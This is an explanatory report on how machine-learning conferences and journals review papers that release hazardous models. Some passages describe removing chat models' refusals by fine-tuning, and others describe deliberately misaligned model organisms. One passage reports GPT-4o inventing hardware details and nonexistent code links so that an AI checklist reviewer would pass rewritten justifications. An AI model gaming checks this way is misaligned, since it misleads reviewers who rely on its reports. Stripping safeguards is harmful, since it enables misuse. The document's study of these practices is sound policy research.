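# Conference and journal ethics review of papers that release dangerous AI models

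## How papers are reviewed and what makes a released model dangerous

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and many of their papers come with a trained model that anyone can download. Most of these models are harmless, but a few could help someone run a fraud, break into a computer network or design a pathogen. Conferences and journals have added review steps to catch such cases. Authors answer questions about possible harm, reviewers can request an opinion from separate ethics reviewers, and some journals have policies on research that others could misuse.

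### From submission to final version

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the largest machine-learning conferences and publishes its review procedure in detail. It received 21,575 submissions for its 2025 meeting, up from 9,467 in 2020, and accepted 5,290, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The meeting had 21,921 technical reviewers, 1,985 area chairs, 240 senior area chairs and 641 ethics reviewers, or about one ethics reviewer for every 34 submissions.

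For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS set 6 May as the deadline for full papers and 24 September as the date for notifying authors of decisions. Its reviewer guidelines for the Evaluations and Datasets track, which has the same timetable as the main track, give the steps in between (NeurIPS, 2026). The ethics review dates come from its May call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026).

| Step | Dates in 2026 | Who acts |
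|---|---|---|
| Submission | by 6 May | authors |
| Technical reviews | 29 May to 25 June | reviewers |
| Ethics review of flagged papers | 6 to 20 July | ethics reviewers |
| First summary of the reviews | 13 to 22 July | area chair |
| Written response | 22 to 27 July | authors |
| Discussion with authors | 27 July to 3 August | authors, reviewers, area chair |
| Discussion without authors | 3 to 10 August | reviewers, area chair |
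| Final summary and recommendation | 10 to 17 August | area chair, with senior area chair |
| Notification of decisions | 24 September | program chairs |

Under the NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook, authors submit a single PDF with up to nine pages of main text, followed by references, any appendices and a checklist on responsible research. They can also attach a ZIP file of code and data, up to 100 megabytes. Most language models are far too large to fit. One with seven billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. So unless the authors add a link, reviewers get a description of the model but not the model itself.

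Review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. Authors may still post a preprint (a public copy of the paper, usually on the arXiv server) under their own names before or during review, but NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for it. This is a sensible guard against bias, but it also means that if the authors have already put the model online, a reviewer who follows the rules will not search for its page.

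Reviewers are fellow researchers, often with a paper of their own under review at the same venue. They judge a submission's quality, clarity, significance and originality and give it an overall score from 1 to 6. The review form also has boxes for serious ethical concerns, including one for safety and security. Ticking one of these boxes raises an ethics flag. The area chair, who oversees a batch of papers and finds reviewers for them, can also raise a flag. Flagged papers go to ethics reviewers, who assess only the ethical concern and take up to five papers each.

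Authors see all of this, including the ethics comments, on 22 July. They can answer each review in up to 10,000 characters, but they cannot upload a revised paper, attach files, or include links unless a reviewer has asked for code. During the discussion, an author criticized for posting a risky model can therefore promise to restrict it but cannot submit a paper that describes the restriction.

The area chair then weighs the reviews and the response, and decides with a senior area chair whether to accept the paper. Each senior area chair oversees about ten area chairs. Program chairs run the whole process and finalise the decisions. Ethics reviewers advise but cannot reject a paper. In extreme cases, the program chairs can reject one on ethical grounds, however good the science.

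After a paper is accepted, its authors prepare a final version, called the camera-ready copy. They get one extra page, and NeurIPS expects them to address the reviewers' comments. They can still make minor changes for a short time after the conference.

### What a journal editor can do that a conference chair cannot

A journal does not have to finish its reviews by a conference date. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is a useful comparison because it covers the same field and uses the same submission website. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, an action editor oversees each paper, picks at least three reviewers and makes the decision. Authors can upload new versions during the discussion phase, which TMLR calls "open-ended". If the editor accepts a paper on condition of minor revisions, TMLR publishes it only after the editor has confirmed that the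 new version includes them. Authors may revise and resubmit a rejected paper.

Elsewhere, the editor is often a full-time professional. At *Nature* and its sister journals, in-house editors with research experience evaluate each paper first, as the publisher explains in *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions*. They too can send a manuscript back for changes, more than once if necessary.

A journal editor who wants a model moved behind access controls has time to request the change, wait for it and check it, whereas a conference chair has one round of comments and a fixed schedule. The extra time helps less if the model is already public. TMLR accepts papers that are already on arXiv, and it makes every submission public once reviewers are assigned.

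### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training starts with roughly random weights and adjusts them over many examples until the model's outputs are good. Researchers save copies during training, and each saved file is called a checkpoint. The finished file that authors upload with a paper is also a checkpoint.

Fine-tuning means training a model's existing weights a little further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It costs a tiny fraction of the original training, so university groups can afford it. Companies fine-tune their chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them to comply.

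A developer keeps more control over a released model if users receive only its outputs and not its weights. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranks releases in six steps from closed to open: fully closed, staged, hosted, programming-interface access, downloadable and fully open. With hosted or programming-interface access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse, limit how fast anyone sends requests, and cut a user off. Once the weights are downloadable, the developer loses these powers, and users can more easily switch off safety features such as content filters.

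Downloading a model puts a complete, working copy on a machine that the authors do not control. If they later delete the original, they only stop new downloads from that page. People who already have the file can run it offline, alter it and post it again under another name. Few people own the hardware needed to run very large models, which provides some protection. Academic releases get the least of this protection because fine-tuned research models are often small.

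Gated release is the usual compromise. Authors give the model file only to people who request it and accept conditions, or whose identity and purpose the authors have checked. Solaiman calls gating a downloadable model "unreliable as a technical mechanism", since an approved user can send the weights to someone else. Delaying the release of the file can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on hosted servers, planning to release the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Solaiman still considers gating a worthwhile barrier, which seems right because it stops casual downloaders, though not determined ones, and gives the authors a record of who asked.

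### Four kinds of hazardous model

A model is hazardous if its weights could materially help someone cause serious harm, whether or not its makers intended that. Academic papers produce several kinds of hazardous model.

Some dangerous models are chat models altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Researchers make them to find out how easily safety training can be undone. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., NeurIPS 2024) showed that a small internal change to each of 13 open chat models stopped them from refusing harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities.

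Safety researchers also deliberately build models that misbehave. They call these "model organisms", like the mice that biologists breed with a disease in order to study it. For *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on bad advice in narrow fields such as medicine. The models then also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The team published the models so that others could look for the cause.

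Biological design models work on DNA or proteins instead of text. The Arc Institute and its partners released one such model, Evo 2, with open weights in 2025. It was trained on genomes from all domains of life and can generate new DNA sequences. As a precaution, its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data, but someone with the weights and a set of viral genomes could try to undo this by fine-tuning.

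Voice and face generators are the most ordinary of the four and probably the easiest to misuse. F5-TTS, by Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024), imitates a speaker's voice from a short recording. The team released the model's checkpoints, and the paper appeared at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

None of these teams intended harm, but their work is dual use, the usual term for research that serves good ends and can also be turned to harm. The European Union's trade rules apply the term to goods with both civilian and military applications. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) proposes a definition meant to fit language technology better, namely the malicious reuse of research products whose makers had no harmful intent. This excludes accidental harms, such as a translation system that gets gender wrong, and tools whose main purpose is harmful.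 Life scientists have a narrower term, dual-use research of concern, for work whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten health or security.

However, intent is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A model organism fits Kaffee and colleagues' definition because its makers mean well, yet it misbehaves as soon as someone runs it. What a model can do therefore matters more than why it was trained when a reviewer decides whether to flag a paper.

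Between April and June 2022, Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on language technology. Of the 48 who completed the questionnaire, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their own research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse, the most common answer, from 31.8%, was that they took no steps. Those who did consider misuse did so mostly while choosing a project and writing it up, and less after submitting the paper. The sample was very small and self-selected, and the survey predates ChatGPT, so the percentages deserve little weight. It is still plausible that researchers do less about misuse than their stated concern suggests, and that their attention to it drops when the conference is reviewing the paper.

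### The argument over open weights

The first argument for releasing weights is that outsiders can learn much more about a model by examining its internals than by only sending it questions. Solaiman notes that hosted access limits external research. Releasing weights also helps with replication, because if a paper's claim is about a particular trained model, other groups need that model to test the claim. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics lists weights among the things authors can share for this purpose, but also calls for safeguards on high-risk models. Researchers also need misbehaving models to practise on to work out how to detect or repair them. Solaiman adds the political argument that if only large companies hold capable models, those companies decide what gets studied and whose interests count.

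*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology. It argues that open-weight AI raises the risk that terrorists or other rogue actors will build weapons or attack infrastructure, and that states should protect the weights of the most advanced systems much as they protect other sensitive information. The paper is about frontier systems, not models like a voice cloner from a university lab. Part of its reasoning still applies to small models, because authors who were too cautious can release a withheld model later, but a careless release cannot be undone.

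Much of the disagreement over releasing a model comes down to how much it adds to what people can already get. If a chat model is freely downloadable and a paper explains how to remove its refusals, withholding the altered copy delays a skilled attacker by perhaps an afternoon and mainly stops people who could not have done the work themselves. Withholding the weights of a biological design model trained from scratch is a stronger barrier, because few groups have the computing power and curated data to train one, even with a published method. A rule that every model must be released, or that every model must be withheld, gets one of these cases wrong. Someone has to assess each model individually, and peer review is one of the few points at which a person outside the research team reads about the model and has the power to object.

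How useful that power is depends on whether anyone in the review process looks at how authors store their checkpoints and who they share them with, how often reviewers flag hazardous models, and what a reviewer, chair or editor can still change after release. Authors who posted their weights on the day of the 2026 NeurIPS deadline would have had them online for eleven weeks before reading any reviews.

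## What NeurIPS asks authors to say about impact and release

NeurIPS requires authors to answer questions about possible harm when they submit a paper, weeks before reviewers read it. This is the conference's first chance to influence what happens to a model, and its only chance before release if authors post the weights on the day they submit. NeurIPS has changed the questions several times since 2020, and they now include one about safeguards for models that people could easily misuse.

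### From a statement to a checklist

In 2020 NeurIPS began to require every submission to include a broader-impact statement describing the ethical aspects of the work and its possible consequences for society, good and bad. NeurIPS also set up an ethics review that year but had no public guidelines on what counted as an ethical problem, as Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues acknowledged in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (2021).

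The requirement lasted one year. In 2021 the program chairs replaced the statement with a checklist that authors attach to the paper. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) write in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that feedback from authors and a workshop on the statements had convinced them that researchers wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom over where in the paper to discuss it. The checklist included a question about negative social impact alongside questions about reproducibility, limitations and data. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "n/a" and could add a short justification.

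In 2020 the impact statement did not count towards the page limit. From 2021 a discussion of impact in the main text did count, although the chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra room for it. Authors who discuss misuse in the main text therefore have less room for results, which they know are more likely to get the paper accepted. NeurIPS still tells authors that they need no separate section on impact and can put the discussion anywhere, including the supplementary material.

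NeurIPS has since asked less of authors on mitigation. In its checklist guidelines, NeurIPS (2022) told authors who identified a negative impact that they "should also discuss any mitigation strategies", and gave gated release as the first example. The guidelines for the 2026 meeting use "could" instead of "should". They also lack the 2022 reminder that foundational research can affect society. By 2023 the checklist question itself began "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper", as the computer scientist Jessica Hullman pointed out in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024). Hullman adds that the idea has spread to other venues, including the International Conference on Machine Learning, which later introduced its own requirement for impact statements.

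Between its 2022 and 2024 checklists, NeurIPS also added the safeguards question, which is specifically about release.

### What authors wrote in their statements

Two studies examined the 2020 statements. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a sample and sorted the contents by theme. They recorded how specific and how certain authors were about consequences, which areas they mentioned (such as bias, privacy, labour and the environment) and how they proposed to reduce harm. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, compiled the statements from all the 2020 papers into a public dataset and measured, among other things, how willing authors were to discuss harms as well as benefits. They concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance.

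The 2021 papers are a better test of what authors do by choice, because NeurIPS encouraged them to discuss negative impacts but no longer required them to. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) searched the final versions of the accepted papers for phrases such as "broader impact" and "societal impact", and found a statement in 768 papers, or 32.9%. The median statement in the main text was 113 words long, compared with 136 words in 2020.

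The search could have missed papers that discussed harm in other words. Liu and colleagues read a dozen of the 1,566 papers the search had not flagged and found no such discussion, but a dozen is a small sample. If one in ten of the 1,566 had contained a discussion, a sample of that size would still have included none of them about 28% of the time, and the true share of papers with a statement would be nearer 40%. Either way, most authors left the subject out once they were free to.

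The team then read a random sample of 231 statements closely and coded what the authors wrote.

| What the statement contained | Statements | Share of 231 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive impacts, alone or beside negative ones | 84 | 36% |
| Harm from use outside the intended setting | 41 | 18% |
| Harm from malicious users | 33 | 14% |
| A proposed way to reduce harm | 26 | 11% |
| A claim that theoretical work has no social impact | 18 | 7.8% |
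| A way to reduce harm that the authors had already put in place | 5 | 2.2% |

Most of these papers released nothing dangerous, so the last figure is less alarming than it looks. The row on malicious users is more informative. In 33 statements the authors described someone who might abuse their work, but only five statements in the whole sample reported a measure already in place. So at least 28 groups identified a possible abuser and reported no action against one. Not all five measures were relevant to release. One was a more efficient algorithm that reduced the environmental impact of training large models.

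Liu and colleagues also describe how authors passed responsibility to others. Some left practitioners to use the method with care, and some left the problem to future research. Others argued that their paper had the same risks as the rest of its subfield and added no new ones. This last argument is sometimes correct, but any author in a subfield can make it, including those whose papers together make the subfield more dangerous.

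The study covers only accepted papers and predates ChatGPT and the safeguards question. A group could also have restricted its model without saying so in its statement. The numbers are good evidence that authors say little about release when asked a general question about impact, but they are weak evidence of how authors behave today.

### The safeguards question

In item 11 of the 16 on its 2026 list, NeurIPS asks whether authors have safeguards for the "responsible release of models with a high risk for misuse", such as pretrained language models. NeurIPS explains that these models need safeguards that allow controlled use, such as requiring users to follow usage guidelines or restricting access to the model.

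*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the version printed in the 2024 paper template, which has small but important differences. Authors had to say whether the paper *describes* safeguards, so a group that had good safeguards but forgot to mention them would have to answer "No". The question covered data as well as models, with image generators and scraped datasets among the examples. The guidance also added safety filters to the list of possible safeguards.

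Neither version defines "high risk". The example of pretrained language models covers both a harmless model trained on children's stories and one that gives instructions for making a nerve agent. The examples omit voice cloners and biological design models, although both can be high risk. Authors have to decide for themselves whether the question applies to them, and they have the most to gain from deciding that it does not.

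The meaning of "N/A" is also unclear. In the 2024 template, "N/A" on this item meant that the paper posed no such risks, a claim that a reviewer could dispute. The general instructions for 2026 allow a second meaning, that the relevant information is "Not Available". Authors who have not yet decided how to release a model could therefore also answer "N/A", and a reader could not tell them from authors who judged their model safe by that answer alone.

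NeurIPS recognises that effective safeguards are hard to provide and that many papers do not need them, and it asks authors only for a "best faith effort". Authors may answer "No" to any checklist item if they justify it properly, and a "No" or "N/A" is generally not grounds for rejection. Reviewers consider the answers as one factor among several. But if a paper omits the checklist, NeurIPS rejects it without review.

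This leniency makes sense because if a "No" led to rejection, authors would write "Yes" and stretch the truth, and reviewers would learn less. Beygelzimer and colleagues wanted reviewers to reward authors for being open about negative impacts, and NeurIPS still gives reviewers the same advice. But the 2024 template warned authors that reviewers would not look kindly on a "No" to the questions about whether their experiments can be reproduced and whether the abstract matches the results. The safeguards question carried no such warning. An author reading the template would reasonably conclude that irreproducible experiments would hurt a paper's chances of acceptance but missing safeguards would not.

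In 2021, authors could choose whether to include the checklist in the final version of an accepted paper. Now they must include it, and NeurIPS publishes it with the paper. This makes the answers more useful, because anyone can compare a group's answer on safeguards with its model's download page. A false answer is easy to catch later, though by then the model may have been online for months.

### What the Code of Ethics adds

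NeurIPS drew up ethics guidelines in 2021 and followed them with a fuller Code of Ethics in 2023. Authors must confirm on the checklist that they have read the Code and that their research conforms to it. Reviewers can flag a paper for a possible violation of the Code, but answering "No" on the checklist is not in itself a violation.

Three clauses of the NeurIPS Code bear directly on release. Under the first, models with a high risk of misuse or dual use should come with "necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use of the model", such as a code of conduct that users must accept before they get access. Under the second, researchers should make available the information, including weights, that outsiders need to scrutinize and audit what is released. Under the third, every submission should come with enough information for others to reproduce the results, which can include code, data,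 weights or a description of the computing resources.

Authors can satisfy all three clauses, although the second and third seem to conflict with the first. The access clause applies to material that authors have decided to release, and it does not require that everyone be able to get it. The reproducibility clause lists weights as one option among several. A group could meet the whole Code by giving its weights to vetted researchers, publishing its evaluation code and describing its method.

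A reviewer who thinks a model is too dangerous for open release can cite the Code, but so can an author who posts everything openly because they think outside scrutiny is more important. The Code does not rank the clauses or describe a case in which the need for control outweighs the benefits of scrutiny. It presents them as proposals for reducing harm, under the heading "Impact Mitigation Measures", and uses "should" throughout.

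Other parts of the Code are stricter. NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits the circulation of work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". NeurIPS evidently does not read the second rule literally, since it accepted the 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues on how to stop chat models from refusing harmful requests. A literal reading would also exclude much security research and most voice cloners. The weapons rule depends on the researchers' primary goal, so it does not cover a biology model that they built for medicine, however useful it would be to someone making a pathogen.

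The penalties have become heavier. The Code's undated web page mentions only the right to refuse to let a work be presented. In the 2026 handbook, NeurIPS also reserves the right to investigate after publication, and lists possible penalties that include revoking a paper's published status and informing the authors' institutions. Authors who falsely confirm that they follow the Code therefore take some risk, at least under the written rules.

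### A worked example

Suppose a university group fine-tunes an open chat model with eight billion parameters until it no longer refuses any request. The group's paper shows how little work this takes, which is a useful warning to companies that rely on safety training. The group must decide what to do with the altered weights and how to fill in the form.

| What the group does with the weights | Truthful answer on safeguards | Justification it could give |
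|---|---|---|
| Keeps them and publishes only the results | N/A | It releases no model |
| Posts them for anyone to download | No | Others can repeat the fine-tuning cheaply, so a barrier would achieve little |
| Posts them on a page where users click to accept terms | Yes | Users must agree to usage guidelines |
| Sends them to researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked | Yes | It restricts access |

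All four answers satisfy the form. The last two are both "Yes", although clicking a button is a much weaker barrier than vetting. The difference appears only in the justification, which NeurIPS treats as optional in its guidelines and describes as one or two sentences long.

A group that posts the weights openly might also want to answer "N/A". That answer would be hard to defend under the 2024 definition, because the group has just shown that its model complies with harmful requests. The group could still argue that the paper adds no risk beyond what is already public, and NeurIPS does not ask under this item how much skill or money the fine-tuning takes.

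For a paper whose contribution is a new model, NeurIPS also asks in its checklist for either a way to access the model or a way to reproduce it. It accepts access limited to registered users, so the group that vets researchers meets this request. The group that withholds its weights has to publish instructions for reproducing the model. Because the fine-tuning is so cheap to repeat, those instructions are almost as dangerous as the weights, and a careful group would also have to think about which training examples and settings to publish.

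Because review is double-blind, NeurIPS holds authors responsible for making sure that reviewers can browse any linked material anonymously. A page that checks users' identities can't meet that condition, so a group that strictly controls access to its model can describe the identity check in the paper but can't let reviewers try it. Reviewers would have to take the group's word that the check exists, or that it will exist by the time of publication. An open download link is much easier to offer under this rule.

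The group could get into trouble with its answer on the Code of Ethics. If it posts the weights without conditions, it will probably still confirm that it follows the Code. A reviewer could reasonably raise an ethics flag on the grounds that a chat model without refusals has a high risk of misuse and the Code calls for controlled use. But the reviewer would have to notice the conflict between two items on a long form and decide it was worth raising.

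### Is the checklist just boilerplate?

Many researchers dislike the checklist. In the best-known complaint, *standard error of what now*, the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht (2025) calls it "ridiculous infantilizing boilerplate". By Recht's count, it had grown to 3,800 words, twice its original length, with three times as many items. Recht quotes the safeguards question as an example of the checklist's silliness and dismisses it as a gesture to people who worry about AI safety.

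Most of the post is about statistics, and Recht mocks the safeguards question without arguing against it. But two of Recht's broader points apply to it. The first is that the chairs called the checklist an experiment but never set up a control group, so nobody knows whether it improves papers. The second is that NeurIPS is strict about formalities but lenient about anything that would inconvenience companies. Recht's example is that authors must explain exactly how they calculated their error bars but need not release their code. The safeguards question fits this pattern because every author has to answer it but no author has to restrict a model.

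Recht is not alone in finding the form excessive. *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, accepts that checklists can be useful but calls this one "a nightmare of bureaucratic" detail. A reply to such complaints on the same blog, under *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025), asks what the critics would do instead. The reply is again about statistics, where authors often print error bars without explaining what they represent, and it argues that scrapping the questions without replacing them amounts to accepting current practice. That argument applies at least as strongly to release, where mistakes are harder to correct than a badly explained error bar.

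Beygelzimer and colleagues originally defended the checklist in modest terms. They wanted authors to think about problems, "hopefully address" them and at least document them. They put the questions in the paper template so that authors would see them early, and tried to keep the burden small. Bengio and colleagues likewise described the 2021 ethics guidelines as material for reflection and expected people to disagree about how serious particular issues were.

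The checklist is fairly well timed as a prompt. Authors see it in the paper template while they are writing up, one of the stages at which the researchers surveyed by Kaffee and colleagues were most likely to consider misuse. For many groups, this is also shortly before they upload the model. A student who has never heard of gated release may learn about it from item 11. Including the item takes NeurIPS almost no effort and could occasionally prevent a careless upload.

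The checklist may not restrain authors who have already made up their minds. Recht complains that it requires too much of authors, but it requires too little information about release. NeurIPS would do better to ask shorter, more factual questions about whether the weights are already public, who can download them and what conditions apply. Authors could answer these in less time than they now need to decide what "high risk" means, and reviewers could immediately see which papers deserved a closer look.

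### Can an AI check the answers?

No published study appears to have examined how researchers who build hazardous models answer the safeguards question. The nearest evidence comes from a trial at the 2024 meeting, in which Goldberg and colleagues offered authors an AI assistant that commented on their checklists before they submitted to the conference. Authors volunteered, and only they saw the results. They submitted papers with checklists to the assistant 234 times, sometimes resubmitting the same paper.

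For each question, the assistant gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the authors' answer and justification, the NeurIPS guidance on that question and the text of the paper. GPT-4 wrote comments and gave a score, which the team converted to one of two grades, "no concerns" or "needs improvement". Every submission received "needs improvement" on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half received it on 12 or more.

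A significant share of authors answered "N/A" on safeguards. Many of them were probably right, since a paper that proves a theorem has no model to safeguard. GPT-4 accepted many "N/A" answers about theory and about research on human participants. Goldberg and colleagues do not list safeguards among the topics where it did so, which suggests that GPT-4 often flagged "N/A" answers on safeguards as incomplete.

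GPT-4's advice on safeguards was mostly vague. The team used GPT-4 again to group the comments by subject. Of the 234 submissions, 199 received general advice about responsible research, ethics and privacy, which included remarks about missing safeguards and dual use, and 58 received suggestions about engaging with communities and other stakeholders. In 52 cases the comments were about transparent methods and reproducibility, and in 14 they promoted open science. Some authors who answered a question about controlling access to a model were advised to share more. This advice may have been filler, but the NeurIPS Code contains the same two aims and gives no more help in choosing between them.

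Authors were still fairly positive. Of the 63 who completed surveys before and after using the assistant, about 70% found it useful and about 70% planned to change something. In 52 comments about problems, the most common complaints were that it was inaccurate (20) and too strict (14). Participants had volunteered to try the tool, and most never returned the second survey, so the figures probably overstate approval somewhat.

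The changes authors made are better evidence of whether a prompt makes people think again. In 40 cases, authors ran the same paper through the assistant twice. They changed at least one answer in 22 of these cases and at least one justification in 39, often more than doubling its length. Three authors changed their answer on social impact from "N/A" to "Yes", which slightly supports the idea that a prompt can make authors reconsider possible harm. But without a comparison group, the team could not show that the assistant caused the changes, and a "Yes" on that question can reflect just one added sentence.

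To test whether authors could cheat, the team also had a second model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's comments without changing the papers. After three rounds, scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. GPT-4o sometimes invented a description of the hardware or a web address for code that did not exist, and the assistant accepted both. NeurIPS (2024) concluded that such a tool could help authors but would probably be a poor substitute for human review.

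GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, and a current one would make fewer of the mistakes that authors complained about. For hazardous models, the assistant's main weakness was that it read only the paper's text and ignored every external link, which a better model alone would not fix. It could assess whether a paper described access restrictions convincingly, but it never opened the download page to check that they were in place. Current AI agents can open a link and try to download a file, so a conference could now automate that check for any model that authors have already posted.

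## What the ACL responsible NLP checklist asks and how authors answer

Many papers on language models appear at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). These conferences share a reviewing service called ACL Rolling Review. Authors submit a paper to a common pool, receive reviews, and can then take both to any conference that accepts them. They must also complete the responsible NLP (natural language processing) checklist. The checklist has no equivalent of the NeurIPS safeguards question, so reviewers have to use more general items to work out how authors are releasing a risky model.

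### Origins and rules

ACL conferences introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2020 to remind authors to report what others would need to repeat their experiments. A separate checklist covered ethics. ACL Rolling Review only encouraged authors to complete both until December 2021, when it introduced a single compulsory form, according to its *Arr Changes December* (2021).

The program chairs of the 2022 meeting of ACL's North American chapter (NAACL) helped develop the new form. They based it largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, the reproducibility checklist and a checklist on responsible data use. In NAACL 2022's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, the chairs explain that organisers of earlier conferences wanted reviewers to flag ethical problems sooner and more consistently. They also assure authors that nobody expects long justifications, only pointers to the relevant sections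 of the paper.

The checklist has 18 detailed questions in five parts. Part A, which every author answers, covers the paper's limitations and risks. Part B covers scientific artifacts, meaning code, datasets and models that the authors used or created. Part C covers computational experiments, part D covers human annotators and participants, and part E covers AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Parts B to E each open with a general question, such as whether the authors used or created any artifacts.

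Authors who answer "Yes" to a detailed question must give the section where the information appears. Those who answer "No" must give a reason or supply the missing information. ACL Rolling Review considers a "No" with a proper reason "perfectly acceptable" and does not reject papers for it. But it rejects submissions without review if they systematically omit section references or reasons. Under its call for papers, submissions with incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can be rejected the same way. These rules cover only "Yes" and "No", so authors who answer "N/A" can leave the box for reasons blank.

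### Four questions that touch a released model

The most direct question is A2, on whether the authors discussed potential risks of their work. ACL Rolling Review's guidance lists malicious uses such as disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance, along with environmental damage, unfairness and privacy breaches. Under the guidance, authors should also consider harms when the technology works as intended, makes mistakes or is misused.

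Gated release appears only once in the guidance, in a list of mitigation strategies under A2. ACL Rolling Review suggests only that authors consider citing earlier work on such strategies. A group could follow this advice by citing a paper on gated release and still post its own weights for anyone to download.

Question B2 is about licences and terms of use, which authors should include with anything they release. These are useful to companies and universities, which generally obey licences, but they will not stop someone who wants to flood a forum with abuse. Authors can also answer "Yes" whether their licence permits every use or forbids harmful ones.

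Under B3, authors state the intended use of their artifacts and whether it is compatible with the conditions on any material they built on. For example, a model trained on data that its owners shared only for research should be used only for research. The guidance on B3 comes closest to requiring safeguards, because it calls for papers to specify efforts to limit use to circumstances in which the data or models "could be used safely". Its only example is a statement published with the data or model, and anyone can download the model without reading that statement.

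The last of the four, B5, concerns documentation of what the artifacts cover, such as the languages, subjects and demographic groups they represent. ACL Rolling Review recommends model cards, the description pages that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. A good model card can also warn users about dangerous abilities, though that is not B5's focus.

ACL Rolling Review frames the whole checklist around transparency, so these questions are about what the paper reports. Authors could truthfully answer "Yes" to all four and still offer an unrestricted download.

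### Why the answers are now public

For the first few years, outsiders could not see completed checklists, so Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) relied on anonymous data from conference organisers for *Reproducibility in NLP*. They analysed 10,405 responses to the older reproducibility checklist from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Of the reviewers who rated the checklist at two of these conferences, 59.9% found it somewhat useful and 17.0% found it very useful.

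Conferences were more likely to accept papers with more "Yes" answers, but they accepted papers with a "Yes" to every item less often than this trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box without checking whether their answers were true. They also cite a similar exercise at NeurIPS 2019, where 38.8% of authors reported that their code was available, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had to confirm it. If authors overstate code availability, which a reviewer can check by clicking a link, their answers about risk deserve at least as much suspicion.

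They also found that, of all the checklist items, a link to code made the biggest difference to how reproducible reviewers thought a paper was, at 0.30 points on a five-point scale. Acceptance rates were nearly the same with or without the link, so withholding code probably did little to hurt a paper's chances. Still, a group that withholds a model for safety reasons may reasonably worry that reviewers will think less of its paper.

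Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the responses to make authors more accountable. ACL 2023 (2023) did so, attaching each checklist to its paper as an appendix and describing this as an incentive for authors. The practice then seems to have lapsed, because ACL Rolling Review's call for papers refers to resuming it. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that checklists would be public from the 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) onwards. The service hoped authors would think more carefully if they knew others would see their answers.

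As with the NeurIPS checklist, anyone can now compare the answers with the paper and the model's download page. Researchers can also study answers in bulk. *ConfReady* (Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,975 ACL responses to test an AI assistant that helps authors fill in the form.

Only accepted papers have public checklists, so outsiders cannot read the answers about risk submitted with rejected papers. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Changelog* for July 2025 mentions a process for submitting checklists with the final version of a paper, so the published answers may differ from the ones reviewers saw.

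### What authors answered at EMNLP 2025

*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) is the first large study of the published forms. It covers 73,922 responses from 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025. The main conference accounts for 1,809 papers and 41,607 responses. The other 1,405 papers and 32,315 responses are from Findings, a companion publication for work that is usually narrower or less exhaustively tested. The study gives the number of papers as 3,124 in one place, but that must be a slip, because 3,214 checklists with 23 questions each (the 18 detailed questions plus one heading for each part) come to exactly 73,922 responses.

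Jinnath and Zhao first extracted the answers with Marker, a program that converts PDF files to structured text. It was right only about 75% of the time because it misread tick boxes and lost some of the written reasons. For the final version, they used an AI model, GPT-5.4 mini, to read the boxes from an image of each page and clean up the reasons from Marker's text. They then checked 2,911 items from 71 papers by hand and found three errors. The extraction is therefore reliable, and any doubts about the study concern how it interprets the answers.

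| Result for the main conference | Figure |
|---|---|
| "Yes", "No" and "N/A" across all questions | 57.8%, 11.3% and 30.9% |
| Papers that "dismiss" risks on A2 | 53% |
| "No" answers with a brief or empty reason | 44.9% of 2,074 |
| "No" answers on A2 with an empty reason | 17.1% of 223 |
| Checklists that contradict themselves | 15.5% of 1,809 |

The 53% combines "No" and "N/A" answers. Jinnath and Zhao count 223 "No" answers on A2, about 12% of the main conference's papers, so the other 41% or so must have answered "N/A". Most authors who avoided the question therefore gave the answer that required no explanation, even though A2 is in the part of the form that every author must complete.

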